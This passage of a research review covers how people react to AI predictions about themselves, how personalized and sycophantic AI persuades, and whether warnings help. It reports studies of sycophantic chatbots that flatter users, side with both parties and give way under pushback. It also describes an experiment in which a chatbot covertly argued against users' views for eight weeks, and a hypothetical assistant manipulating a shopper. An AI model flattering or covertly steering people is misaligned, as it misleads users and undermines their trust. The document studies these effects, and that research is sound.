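A further experiment with 369 people compared sources of the label. People given the life expectancy label chose the longer-lived patient 45% of the time when they thought it came from an AI system and 60% when they thought it came from "expert psychologists", compared with 40% without a label. Only the psychologists' label had a clear effect. The 5-point difference for the AI label means little, because the unlabeled groups in the two experiments also differed by 5 points on much the same task. In an earlier experiment, where 91 people made ten choices before they saw a label, the labels changed nothing, perhaps because people had already settled on a rule.

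Chan and colleagues also asked some participants whether they agreed with their label. Those who rejected the label about dependents went on to choose the patient with the longer life expectancy 81% of the time. This doesn't show that the label provoked defiance, because people who already cared most about life expectancy would reject that label and would have chosen the same way without seeing it.

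Labels can be implicit. In 2016 the marketing researchers Christopher Summers, Robert Smith and Rebecca Walker Reczek reported that people treat a targeted advertisement as a description of themselves if they believe the advertiser chose it because of their browsing. For example, people who saw such an advertisement for an environmentally friendly product saw themselves as greener and were more interested in buying it. The effect required some connection between the label and the person's past behavior. That condition may be easy to meet, since people readily accept generic profiles of themselves.

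### Choosing something else to feel free

People sometimes act against a prediction about themselves. In a 1975 experiment by Hannah and colleagues, participants took a personality test and then chose repeatedly between two card designs. Partway through, the researchers said they could predict the remaining choices with low, medium or high accuracy. In *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?*, Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024) report that participants who heard the medium or high claim went against the predictions more often than those who heard the low one. The predictions were fake, and participants earned the same whatever they chose, so they lost no money by contradicting the researchers.

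*Consumer Choice and Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (André, Carmon and colleagues, 2017) describes a consumer study by Rom Schrift and colleagues, presented at a 2017 symposium. People who believed a computer program could predict their choices from their measured preferences chose options they liked less. People who were told the program could determine how consistent their choices were with those preferences kept to their favorites. The two descriptions mean nearly the same thing, but "consistent" is a compliment to someone's character, while "predictable" suggests that somebody else already knows what they will choose. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Consumer Autonomy Violations and the Coming AI Backlash*, which two of the researchers helped write, people also found "consistent" less threatening.

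The effect disappeared when people ranked the options instead of choosing one, so their tastes had not changed and they knew which option they liked most. They gave up that option only when choosing it would have proved the program right. Neither article gives the number of participants or the size of the effect, so the study shows that people can react this way but not how many do.

How people respond to being predictable depends largely on what the predictor might do with the knowledge. *Can companies really predict what we like online?* (University of Michigan, 2010) describes two experiments with about 200 students by Oscar Ybarra, Jeffrey Sanchez-Burks and Stephen Garcia. In a competitive setting, people became evasive, saying that they had no particular preferences or values and that it all depended on the situation. This makes sense against a rival, who can exploit a correct prediction,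 but two people trying to meet in a crowded city without a phone both want to be predictable. However, the students dodged questions about themselves, which is easier than giving up a favorite option.

### Dividing money after an AI prediction

Few experiments have shown people a real model's prediction of their own next decision. Gorny and colleagues ran one with 754 people in the United States and Britain. Each had 200 points, worth £2, and decided how many to give to an anonymous stranger.

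The researchers first explain why a free person might defy a correct prediction. Someone cares about the result of her choice and also likes to believe that she has free will. If she does exactly what a forecast said, that belief weakens, and if she does something else, it grows stronger. A simplified version of their model shows how far she should go. Suppose that moving a distance d from her favorite choice costs her k × d², because nearby choices are almost as good and distant ones are much worse. Suppose also that the same move is worth a × d to her as proof of her freedom. Her net gain is

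a × d − k × d²

which is largest at d = a / (2k). She therefore moves at least a little whenever proof of freedom is worth anything to her, and she moves half as far if the stakes, k, double. The weak point is a. A man whose wife knows that he will visit his mother on Sunday doesn't usually conclude that he lacks free will, and for him a is zero.

The prediction came from a statistical model trained on about 15,700 decisions in similar experiments. The model used traits such as age, gender, education, employment, income, religiosity and number of siblings to predict whether a participant would give 0 to 50 points, 51 to 100, or 101 to 200. One group saw the prediction and another did not. In a third group, a "human expert" who had tried the tool decided whether participants would see the prediction.

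This is a crude model of people. It was right 61.7% of the time, and the researchers told all participants that it was 85.1% better than a random guess, which is true because a random guess among three ranges is right a third of the time. But about 70% of the earlier decisions fell in the middle range, so always predicting the middle range would have been more accurate. The experiment tests what people do when told that a system can predict them, and it provides little evidence about how they respond to systems that predict them well.

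| | No prediction | AI prediction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of the money given | 35.8% | 31.5% | −4.4 points |
| Average distance outside the predicted range (negative means below it) | −2.9 points | −4.3 points | −1.4 points |

The first difference, roughly 9 pence, is unlikely to be due to chance, although the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 8 points. The second could easily be due to chance. According to the abstract, people gave less when they received a personalized prediction, and the first row supports that. The paper's conclusion also suggests that knowing the prediction "may steer individuals away" from it, but the second row does not support this for participants as a whole.

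Both results can hold because the ranges were wide. A participant who would have given 100 points, an even split, might see that he is expected to give between 51 and 100 and give 80 instead, which is less generous but still as predicted. Among the 460 people whose gifts fell within the predicted range, those who saw no prediction gave 46.8% of their money, and those who saw the AI's prediction gave 5.4 points less. This comparison selects people by what they did after seeing the prediction, so the groups may differ in other ways. Perhaps the range made its lower end look acceptable, but Gorny and colleagues found no difference between the groups in what people thought others would give or considered appropriate, which counts somewhat against this.

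Another result suggests that the content of the prediction may not have mattered much. Giving fell most, by 6.7 points, among people who saw no prediction because the expert had found the tool unhelpful, so seeing a prediction did not cause their drop. The abstract calls this the strongest reduction, but the 2.6-point gap between these people and those whose expert approved the tool could be due to chance. Gorny and colleagues suspect that they resented the expert's decision and treated others less kindly as a result.

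The best evidence of defiance comes from the 346 people who scored above the median on a questionnaire about reactance, the urge to reassert a freedom that feels threatened. Those who saw the AI's prediction ended up about 3.6 points further below their predicted range than similar people who saw none. The rest showed no significant effect. By a rough calculation from the published figures, a gap this large between the two halves would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Participants also filled in the questionnaire after dividing the money, so defying the prediction may well have led some of them to describe themselves as more defiant.

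Reactance may not fully explain even these people's behavior, because they deviated downward on average. Someone predicted to give 51 to 100 points can prove the tool wrong by giving either 40 or 120, but only giving 40 leaves him richer. Like the borrowers, some participants may have used the prediction as an excuse. An experiment in which defying the prediction always costs money would remove that motive.

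### What might decide the direction

These experiments differ in many ways, so comparing them can suggest but not prove why people conform to a prediction or rebel against it. Researchers have tested only some of the likely causes by varying them within a single experiment while holding the others constant.

| Possible cause | Has an experiment varied it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed accuracy | Yes | Higher claims led to more opposite choices in the 1975 study by Hannah and colleagues. |
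| Wording | Yes | "Predictable" drove people from their favorites and "consistent" did not, as André and colleagues report. |
| Rival or partner | Yes, for what people say about themselves | Competition made students evasive. |
| Source of the prediction | Yes | Chan and colleagues found more conformity to psychologists than to AI. Bauer and Gill found less conformity to experts, but only when the investor had overridden a prediction of low repayment. |
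| The person's own reactance | No, people bring it with them | Gorny and colleagues found defiance only in the more reactant half. |
| Flattering or unflattering | Only together with self-interest | Borrowers moved toward both kinds of prediction. |
| Trait or single choice | No | |
| Size of the stakes | No | |

Players in the borrowing game moved further toward the unflattering prediction than toward the flattering one, by 3.0 units compared with 1.3. One might expect the opposite, since the experiment with sham horoscopes showed that people believe flattering predictions more readily. But the unflattering prediction was also the profitable one, so the effect of flattery is hard to separate from the effect of money. A better test would use an unflattering prediction that people lose money by fulfilling. For example, researchers could tell people that they will probably give up before the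 last questions of a paid quiz, and see whether they quit earlier or work on to the end.

Whether a prediction concerns a trait or a choice may explain some of the differences in how people respond, but not all of them. A woman told that she is environmentally conscious can pick whichever way of living up to it she likes, whereas if she is told that she will choose the vanilla yogurt, she can assert herself only by choosing another. In the studies by Summers and Chan and their colleagues, people moved toward the labels they were given, at least weakly, while Hannah's and Schrift's participants moved away from predicted choices. In the borrowing game, however, people conformed to a prediction about a particular act. That prediction also gave borrowers a clue to what another person expected, while the yogurt choice involves nobody else. People may conform when a prediction gives them useful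 information about a situation and rebel when it only shows them that they are predictable, though no experiment has tested this.

The stakes were small throughout. Participants divided £2 or about $3, or allocated hypothetical kidneys. The formula above implies that defiance shrinks as the stakes rise. This fits common sense, since few people would turn down a job they wanted because a program had predicted they would take it. Conformity may not shrink in the same way, because an excuse to keep money is more valuable when the sum is larger.

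None of these experiments included a prediction by someone who knows the participant. Spouses often predict each other's choices aloud, such as what the other will order at a restaurant, and the other sometimes chooses something else because of the prediction. An experiment could show people the same prediction, credited to their partner in one group and to their AI assistant in the other. People may take a partner's prediction as affection and an assistant's as surveillance, or they may find the partner's more irritating because of the couple's long history.

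### Scoring a prediction that its subject has seen

Once people see a prediction, its accuracy no longer measures only how well the model knows them. If people move a share w of the way toward a prediction of an amount, such as the cost of dinner, then

error after showing it = (1 − w) × error if it had stayed hidden

In the dinner example, the app's error falls from $10 to $6, so the app looks 40% better even though it has no more information about the woman than before. If w is −0.5, the error grows to $15, and the app looks worse than it is.

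Bauer and Gill observed the first kind of distortion. The algorithm's accuracy was 19.4% higher when borrowers knew the prediction and knew that the investor had seen it than when they knew neither. If a model is right about 63 people in 100 while its predictions stay hidden, the same gain would make it right about roughly 75. The model would have been wrong about the 12 extra people if its predictions had stayed hidden. A company that scored only the predictions its users had seen would attribute all 12 to its model's skill. Someone relying on that score might then defer to the model more, which would raise the score again.

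André and colleagues warn of the opposite distortion. A company that tells customers how predictable their tastes are may drive them to choices that make its algorithm less accurate. The two distortions can also cancel out. Suppose that a model is right about 63 people in 100. When they see its predictions, 10 people who would have contradicted the model do what it predicted, and 10 who would have confirmed it do something else. The model is still right about 63 people, so judging by its accuracy, showing the predictions had no effect, although 20 people changed their behavior.

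A company can measure accuracy properly by predicting everyone's choices, hiding a random subset of the predictions and scoring only those. Comparing the choices of people who saw their predictions with those of people who did not shows how much the predictions influenced them. The company should make this comparison separately for each predicted choice, since effects in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. It should also avoid retraining the model on choices that people made after seeing its predictions, or at least mark those choices, because otherwise the model learns its own influence as though it were the customers' taste.

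The comparisons with friends and family mostly avoid this problem. Nobody told Facebook users what the program had predicted before they filled in the questionnaire, and the museum visitors rated the jokes before their partners or the recommender predicted the ratings. But an assistant that tells its user every day what she will enjoy may influence what she does. To compare its forecast with her husband's on whether she will still be exercising in March, both forecasts would have to be recorded in January, and she should not see either until April. If she saw in January that the assistant gave her a 25% chance, she might give up because of it, or keep exercising to prove it wrong.

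## Whether being known makes a person easier to influence

The borrowers who saw a prediction of their own repayment shifted their behavior toward it, although nobody had designed the predictions to make them pay more or less. A persuader wants to move someone in a particular direction, and knowing that person may help.

Suppose a shop sets up an AI assistant to sell a man the more expensive of two mattresses. The assistant could mention that his back has hurt since March. It could say that it has compared both mattresses with everything it knows about him, and recommend the expensive one without saying why. Or it could agree that he works too hard and deserves something nice, so that he feels understood and listens to what it says next.

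A system needs an accurate model of the man to mention the back pain. It can claim to have consulted such a model without having one, as long as he believes the claim, and it can agree with him using only the message he has just typed. A system could therefore gain influence by seeming to know someone, without predicting anything about him better than his wife does.

### Messages fitted to the person

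Researchers studied tailored messages long before chatbots. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of more than 700 experiments in which tailoring a message had an average effect of about r = 0.20 on attitudes, intentions and behavior. If half the people get a tailored message and half get a general one, an effect of that size means that a random person from the first group responds more favorably than a random person from the second about 61% of the time.

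In 2017 Sandra Matz and colleagues reported that Facebook users clicked and bought more often when the wording of an advertisement suited their personality. People had to write each version of those advertisements. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz, Teeny and colleagues used ChatGPT to write messages matched to people's psychological profiles. Across four studies with 1,788 people, these messages influenced people more than unmatched ones did.

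Much of the evidence from this period is people's ratings of how persuasive a message seems. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, for example, people rated real political advertisements as more persuasive when the text's predicted appeal to open-minded readers matched their own openness. Such ratings can mislead, because in the experiment by Eder and colleagues, the AI that people found more persuasive influenced them less.

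Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, measured how 900 people's opinions changed in ten-minute debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. They told each person which side to argue, against either another participant or GPT-4. They gave some opponents the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

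In one study, people debated either GPT-4 or another person, and some opponents were given personal details about the person they were debating. Compared with debating a human who lacked those details, debating GPT-4 with them raised a person's odds of agreeing more with the opponent afterwards by 81.2%. Debating GPT-4 without them raised the odds by 21.9%, which could easily be chance. Human opponents were no more persuasive when they had the details.

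The 81.2% combines the effect of facing a machine with the effect of its knowing something. Isolating the second effect requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the details. The researchers first reported that difference as statistically significant (P = 0.04), but *Author Correction* (2026) attributed the result to a calculation error. The details raised the odds by 48.7% (P = 0.07), with a plausible range from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher. If the two versions of GPT-4 had moved two people by different amounts, the informed version would have moved its person further about 60% of the time, though the true figure could be between 49% and 69%. Only 150 people faced each version, so the results are compatible with a large advantage or with none.

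Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran a far larger test with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model for about nine minutes on average, then rated the statement again. When a model's only instruction was to be as persuasive as it could, people ended 8.34 points closer to its position than people who had no such conversation.

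The researchers tried three ways of personalizing. They gave the model the person's initial rating and written reasons for it, trained models on past conversations labeled with this information, or used a second model that had the information to pick the most persuasive of several replies. On average, personalizing added 0.43 points, and no personalization method in any of the studies added more than 1 point. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence added 2.29 points. For open-source models, using a second model to pick the replies added 2.32 points, whether or not the second model had the person's information. These stronger methods also made the models' claims less accurate.

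The two results don't contradict each other, because the range in the debate experiment includes effects as small as Hackenburg's. If people's changes of opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a difference of 0.43 points four times out of five takes about 34,000 people in each group. An experiment with 150 in each group will usually miss a difference that small, and when it does detect one, the estimate will be far too large.

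Differences in study design may also have produced the different effects. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so it had to choose among arguments, and information about the listener could help with that choice. Hackenburg's models had several turns and often made ten or more factual claims. With that much space, a persuader can use every good argument, including the one that suits the listener.

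In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts found that GPT-4's political messages were no more persuasive when it tailored them to a reader's attributes. GPT-4 used up to nine attributes, according to *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024). Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz objected that tailoring to someone's age or party should help only if the person cares about it, and that personality or moral values would be a better basis for tailoring. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed that their result did not show that personalization could never work, since they had tested only one model and one way of prompting it.

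### When personal details help and when they hurt

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, found that personal details can weaken an argument. In their study, 407 people in the UK read about an invented city that wanted a flood barrier, and about experts who recommended setting money aside for the barrier's risks. Participants then chatted with GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated. In one version, it told participants that it would explain its points through their field of work or study or a hobby, and used analogies from that field.

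Tailoring its answers lowered the assistant's influence. People's confidence in the experts, rated from 0 to 100, fell about 7 points less than when the assistant gave the same arguments plainly. A warm style with praise and emojis reduced the assistant's influence by about as much. When the assistant combined tailoring and warmth, confidence fell roughly as much as when it used neither, and the researchers can only guess why. The 7-point difference is also uncertain, because the tailored answers were longer and easier to read, and the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for that. Between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the chat, with no detectable difference between the versions.

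In the stock experiment by Rahman and colleagues, personal details instead made the AI more influential. This may be because the details were relevant to the decision. Having two children and a mortgage affects which shares someone should hold, so mentioning them seems to give her a reason. But a nurse who hears a flood barrier compared to a hospital ward learns nothing about whether the barrier's budget is too high. If this is right, knowing someone should give a persuader more influence over her decisions about her own life than over her views on policy. No experiment has yet compared the two directly.

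A persuader can also be wrong about a person. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared donation appeals fitted to the reader, appeals written for a different sort of reader, and general appeals in two studies. The fitted appeals raised more than the general ones in only one study, while the misfitted appeals did worse than the general ones in both.

So accuracy matters to a persuader, and one can calculate how much. If a fitting appeal gains g over a general one, a misfitting appeal loses l, and the person model is right with probability p, tailoring pays when

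p × g > (1 − p) × l

or p > l / (g + l). If a good fit adds 10 cents to a donation and a bad fit takes away 15, the model must be right more than 60% of the time. A persuader who is free to use the general appeal whenever it is unsure can avoid most of the loss. This is the basis of an argument in *Persuasion with Large Language Models* that a personalized approach always has more options than a general one, so that asking whether it can help is not very informative.

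Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, tested a more intimate kind of knowledge, people's physical reactions during a conversation. Each of 24 people wore a virtual reality headset and held four conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they had chosen. In two of the conversations, the model received data from the headset's sensors on how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied during each turn. People's ratings moved toward the model's position in 53% of the conversations with this data and 26% of those without it.

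That is a large difference, but when the model had the signals, it was also instructed to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. On average, 68% of its replies contained a question mark with the signals, compared with 92% without them. It may have persuaded people by asserting more and asking less, regardless of their heart rates. Giving the model a stranger's heart rate with the same instructions would show whether the signals themselves mattered.

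| Experiment | What the AI had about the person | What difference it made |
|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic facts | Odds of agreeing more with the AI 48.7% higher, possibly chance |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Initial opinion and reasons, in some versions also nine demographic and political facts | 0.43 more points of movement out of 100 |
| Rahman and colleagues | Job, household, income, values and similar facts | 24 percentage points more people changed their ranking |
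| Yazan and colleagues | Field of work or study, hobbies | About 7 points less movement out of 100 with a neutral tone |
| Wei and colleagues | Heart rate and pupil size | 0.57 more points of movement on a scale from 1 to 7 |

### When people believe that the system knows them

Researchers have hardly tested whether merely believing that an AI knows them makes people easier to influence. There seems to be no published experiment in which a language model gives everyone the same arguments but tells only some of them that it has studied them. The closest evidence comes from a dating site and a fake medical device.

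The dating site OkCupid showed users a percentage for how well they matched each other. OkCupid's *We Experiment On Human Beings!*, by its co-founder Christian Rudder, describes showing some badly matched pairs a false score. MediaPost reports that among users with a real score of 30%, 17% of those shown 90% went on to exchange at least four messages, compared with 10% of those shown the true score. OkCupid also told some well-matched pairs that they were a bad match. Pairs did best when they were a good match and were told so, but Rudder concluded that "the mere myth of compatibility works just as well as the truth".

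An exchange of messages takes two people, so the rise in exchanges is larger than the rise in each person's willingness. If both must be willing and each decides independently, a rise from 10% to 17% means that each person's willingness rose from about 32% to 41%. That is still a considerable effect for a displayed number. However, these are the company's own figures, and its users had chosen the site because they expected it to find them a match.

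In *Presenting a sham treatment as personalised increases the placebo effect*, Sandra, Olson and colleagues (2023) had much tighter control over what people believed. They applied painful heat to the forearms of 85 volunteers, who sometimes used a sham pain-relief machine. All the volunteers gave saliva for a sham genetic test. The experimenter told one group that the results would be used to adjust the machine to their bodies, and turned its dials in front of them. The experimenter told the other group that the test had shown they were eligible.

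With the machine, pain intensity fell by 11% among volunteers who believed it was personalized and by 3% among the others. The assistant who ran the pain test didn't know which group a volunteer belonged to, so she could not have encouraged one group more. But pain depends partly on what people expect to feel, and expectation may not affect a belief about flood barriers in the same way.

Claiming to know someone can also fail to persuade them. Participants in the trial by Akbulut and colleagues were less willing to take advice from a model that acted personalized before it knew anything about them. In the headset experiment, people heard halfway through that the chatbot would read their heart rate and pupils. When it then argued without receiving these signals, they rated its persuasiveness at about 1.9 out of 7, compared with 2.3 when it had argued without them before the announcement. This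 too could be an effect of order, since every participant heard the announcement at the same point.

People may welcome being known well by a helper but guard against it with an opponent, which would fit all of these results. The dating site and the pain machine offered people something they wanted, while the chatbot in the headset was arguing against them. The students who became evasive about themselves when competing were also facing opponents. If this explanation is right, a commercial assistant that helps its user and also sells things would have more influence the more it looked like a helper.

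### Agreement that feels like understanding

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. It can make people feel known by a system that has learned almost nothing about them.

In 2026, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in *Science* that people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic AI became less willing to repair the relationship than people who discussed one with an AI that did not flatter them. They also became more convinced that they were right and trusted the flattering AI more.

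In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues used the same kind of AI. They instructed GPT-4o to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and morally acceptable, so its verdict was set before the user described the quarrel. Afterwards they asked people how far the chatbot had made them feel understood, seen and cared for. People can feel understood because someone grasps their situation or because someone takes their side, and researchers cannot easily tell which from a questionnaire filled in after a chat.

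An AI system's agreement is worthless as evidence if it would have agreed with the user whatever he had done. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) measured how often a model sides with both people in a conflict. They took 1,591 conflicts from an internet forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and gave GPT-5.4-mini each conflict twice, once from each side. With no special instructions, the model told both sides that they were not at fault in 25% of the conflicts. The figure was 63% when the model was instructed to put agreement first, and still 19% when it was instructed to put accuracy first.

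Naveed and Fain also had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, with one of four versions of the model. One put accuracy first, one was the ordinary model, and two were sycophantic to different degrees. With each version, people changed their opinion rating in 36% to 39% of discussions, so sycophancy appeared to make no difference.

But counting changed opinions and measuring the weight of advice are both poor ways to detect the influence of agreement, because agreement mostly leaves opinions unchanged. The effect should appear in people's confidence instead. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accurate version and in 3.6% of discussions with the ordinary one. After correction for testing many outcomes, the evidence for an overall difference between the four versions was borderline. If the difference is real, agreement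 influences people by removing occasions for doubt, and they don't notice because their opinions stay the same.

People rated the accurate version lower than the other three for respect (3.66 out of 5, against 4.47 for the most sycophantic) and for satisfaction. They also trusted it less than the ordinary model (3.73 against 4.26). They may have disliked its tone rather than its independence, but Naveed and Fain could not separate the two. Making the model more sycophantic than usual did not raise its ratings, perhaps because the ordinary model already agreed with users so often.

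None of these experiments gave the AI a history with its user. An assistant with a year of memories could flatter more convincingly, for example by recalling other times the user's sister was unreasonable. It could also challenge the user, as an old friend might, by recalling that they have fallen out with three people over the same thing.

### Whether a warning helps

Warning labels, the simplest remedy, lowered trust in the sycophantic AI, but people felt just as understood and the labels did not reliably reduce its influence. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues showed the labels in a banner above the chat. The mildest said only that the chatbot was an AI, the next added that it might validate people even when they were wrong, and the strongest added that such validation had harmed people's relationships.

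The contrast between trust and influence is less sharp than the study's title suggests. The two stronger banners lowered people's rating of the AI's objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations, and their belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09. In a study of this size, 0.11 is barely statistically significant and 0.09 narrowly misses. The researchers had decided in advance to treat a banner as ineffective only if they could rule out an improvement of 0.15, which they could not do for people's belief that they were right. The result for willingness to repair the relationship is firmer, since it hardly changed and the researchers could rule out a meaningful improvement for the strongest banner.

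Carrella and colleagues had better odds of detecting an effect. In three studies with 666, 432 and 669 people, they showed participants political advertisements, some of which matched the participant's level of openness. Half of the matched advertisements came with a popup warning that the advertisement seemed written to appeal to that person and was probably psychological targeting. People rated the matched advertisements as more persuasive than the others, with or without the popup. Each study had at least a 94% chance of detecting a 5% drop in persuasiveness. The warning did not change people's ratings, which are usually the easiest thing for a warning to change.

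Telling people about an AI's motive may work slightly better. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), researchers told some shoppers that a chatbot would promote certain products and labeled those products as sponsored. These shoppers picked a sponsored product 55.5% of the time, 5.7 percentage points less often than people who got no such notice. The difference could be due to chance, but a true drop of about 10 points would also fit the data.

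Warnings that an argument was tailored may fail because they don't tell people how much to correct for. Someone who gets such a warning doesn't know what the untailored argument would have been, or how far it would have moved him. He can dismiss the argument entirely, which is a mistake if it is sound, or discount it by an amount he has no way of estimating. Showing him the general version beside the tailored one would let him compare them. For a quarrel, the equivalent would be to show him what the assistant says when it hears the other side's account.

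### Influence by people who know us

Spouses and friends also use what they know about each other to influence each other. A wife who wants her husband to see a doctor will bring up his father, who waited too long, rather than statistics, and she will do it after dinner. She also agrees with him when he needs it, and he follows her advice partly because he believes she knows him. If this is acceptable in a marriage, it is hard to see why an AI system's influence would be wrong just because the system knows the person.

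The experiments cannot show whether a partner or an AI has more influence, because none of them had both try to persuade the same person. The debate experiment offers only a hint, since its human opponents were no more persuasive when given six facts about a stranger, and a wife knows far more than that about her husband. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found insufficient evidence of an overall difference in persuasiveness between models and humans.

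The objection is strongest on motive. Friends and family have interests of their own. A husband may press his wife to turn down a job because he doesn't want to move, and a controlling partner who knows what frightens her can do far more harm than a chatbot. But most friends and relatives share the consequences of their advice. A friend who always takes a man's side will eventually have to deal with someone who never apologizes, whereas a company may gain a satisfied customer. People also usually know what those close to them want. A husband who knows that his wife would like to live nearer her parents can allow for that when she praises a house there, but the user of an assistant may not know that the company behind it earns a commission on what it recommends.

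Scale matters even when the effect on each person is tiny. Suppose a million people hold opinions centered on the middle of a 100-point scale, with a standard deviation of 25. Moving everyone by the 0.43 points that Hackenburg's models gained from personalization would push about 7,000 of them past the midpoint, all in the same direction. The influence of a million wives with different aims would largely cancel out. But the 8.34 points that a model gained without knowing anything about its listeners would push about 130,000 people past the midpoint. For political opinions at least, the main danger of scale comes from persuasive machines in general, and personal knowledge adds little.

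A system also needs an opportunity to persuade. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), researchers recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot. For eight weeks, some people's chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. This moved their views by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth as much as one openly persuasive conversation (0.36). A chatbot mostly waits for its user to raise a subject, whereas a spouse can bring it up unprompted. This limit protects people much less on subjects they raise themselves, such as their marriages and health.

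An AI system could in principle be easier to hold accountable than a friend or relative. Nobody can inspect a wife's reasons for mentioning her father-in-law, but a company could record which personal facts its assistant used in each reply and let an auditor see them. Wei and colleagues recommend such logs for body signals, along with a mode that truly switches the sensing off. The researchers who ran the eight-week experiment add that open persuasion, the kind that worked, is easier to regulate and more likely to anger customers. At present, though, users rarely have such records, while a friend who gives bad advice has to face the person who took it and may lose the friendship.

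The clearest difference between being known by a spouse and being known by an AI assistant is the ability to answer back. A husband knows his wife about as well as she knows him, so he can hear in her tone that she has already decided, and can tell her that she is using his father against him. He doesn't know an assistant nearly as well. He can argue with it, but he often wins too easily. When Naveed and Fain had a simulated user repeatedly push GPT-5.4-mini toward a wrong answer, the ordinary version ended with the right answer only 60% of the time, the version instructed to put accuracy first 82%, and the most sycophantic version 9%. A man who wants to be told that he need not apologize can probably get an assistant to say so if he keeps at it. His wife may hold out longer, particularly if he owes the apology to her.

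## What happens to the standing of friends and family

A man may find that his AI assistant predicts his choices better than his wife does and still feel that she knows him. Schroeder and Fishbach (2024), in *Feeling known predicts relationship satisfaction*, use "feeling known" to mean a person's belief that somebody else knows them. They asked people how accurately their mother, for example, knew their mood at any given moment, their life goals and their preferences whenever they made a choice, but did not test the mothers themselves. People answered on a scale from 1 (she never knows the right answer) to 7 (she always does).

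*AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) describes feeling heard as perceiving that one is understood, validated and valued. The feeling concerns a particular exchange, so a stranger on a train can make a woman feel heard in ten minutes while knowing almost nothing about her. A classifier can predict her questionnaire answers accurately without making her feel heard, since she may not know that it exists.

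According to research that Schroeder and Fishbach cite, spouses too often have a mistaken sense of how well they know each other. That sense predicts their satisfaction better than their actual knowledge does. A husband therefore loses standing with his wife if she comes to feel less known by him or takes her troubles elsewhere, not merely because a model predicts her better than he does.

### Being known and knowing

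Schroeder and Fishbach asked 100 people in romantic relationships how well their partner knew them, how well they knew their partner, and how happy and satisfied they were. Satisfaction correlated 0.66 with feeling known and 0.48 with feeling that one knows the partner. But the two beliefs also correlated 0.70 with each other, so some of each figure may be due to the other belief. Regression separates them. If all three measures are in standard deviations, then

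effect of feeling known = (0.66 − 0.48 × 0.70) / (1 − 0.70²) = 0.64

Among people who think they know their partners equally well, those who feel better known are much more satisfied. Feeling that one knows the partner has an effect close to zero (0.03 in the paper) when feeling known is held constant. In a sample of 406 people rating a parent or sibling, the effect was 0.59 for feeling known and 0.18 for feeling that one knows the relative.

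The causation could also be reversed, because happy people may assume that their partners know them. In a further study, 403 people thought of either a friend who knew them better than they knew the friend, or a friend they knew better than the friend knew them. The first group rated the friendship 5.25 out of 7, and the second 5.01. The difference is small, and the two groups were describing different kinds of friend, so the study doesn't settle which causes which.

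If feeling known matters more than knowing, people might get much of what they want from an assistant that remembers them, even though they know nothing about it. But Schroeder and Fishbach think feeling known matters because people want support. In relationships where people received little support, feeling known no longer predicted satisfaction better than knowing did. An assistant can offer advice and kind words at any hour, but it can't give practical help such as picking up children from school.

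### Feeling heard by a machine

Yin and colleagues gave participants a reply written by either an AI system or a person, and told them that an AI or a person had written it, whether or not this was true. People felt more heard when the reply came from the AI, and also when they believed it came from a human.

USC Marshall's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Can Help People Feel Heard* reports that the two effects roughly canceled each other out. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports that when the labels were accurate, people felt equally heard by the AI and the humans. The humans had no training in giving support and were not the participants' friends or relatives.

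People who open a chatbot know they are talking to an AI, so the reply labeled as AI best matches their situation, and it did no better than a stranger's. The unlabeled AI reply is more like a text message from a friend who secretly had a chatbot write it. But USC Marshall also reports that people who felt positive about AI marked its replies down less, so regular chatbot users may feel more heard than the average participant did.

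In a follow-up study, outside raters found that the AI system kept more to emotional support, while people offered more practical suggestions. Yin and colleagues think that too many suggestions can make someone feel less heard. But friends and relatives often know enough about a person's situation to make good suggestions. For example, a sister might know that the landlord still owes a deposit and suggest sending a letter today, which may be more useful than a chatbot's reply, even if it is less soothing.

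People do not always choose the replies they rate highest. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Joshua Wenger and colleagues let participants decide whether a human or ChatGPT would respond to them. *The AI Empathy Paradox* reports that they chose the human 57% to 62% of the time across four studies, although they rated ChatGPT's replies as more empathetic and better at making them feel heard. They may value being heard by a person apart from the quality of the reply, as with the woman who would rather ask her friend to recommend a film.

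In *Third-party evaluators*, people also rated AI replies as more compassionate than those of human experts, but the raters were reading replies to somebody else. None of these experiments compared an AI system with a participant's own spouse, relative or friend.

### Closeness without any knowledge of the person

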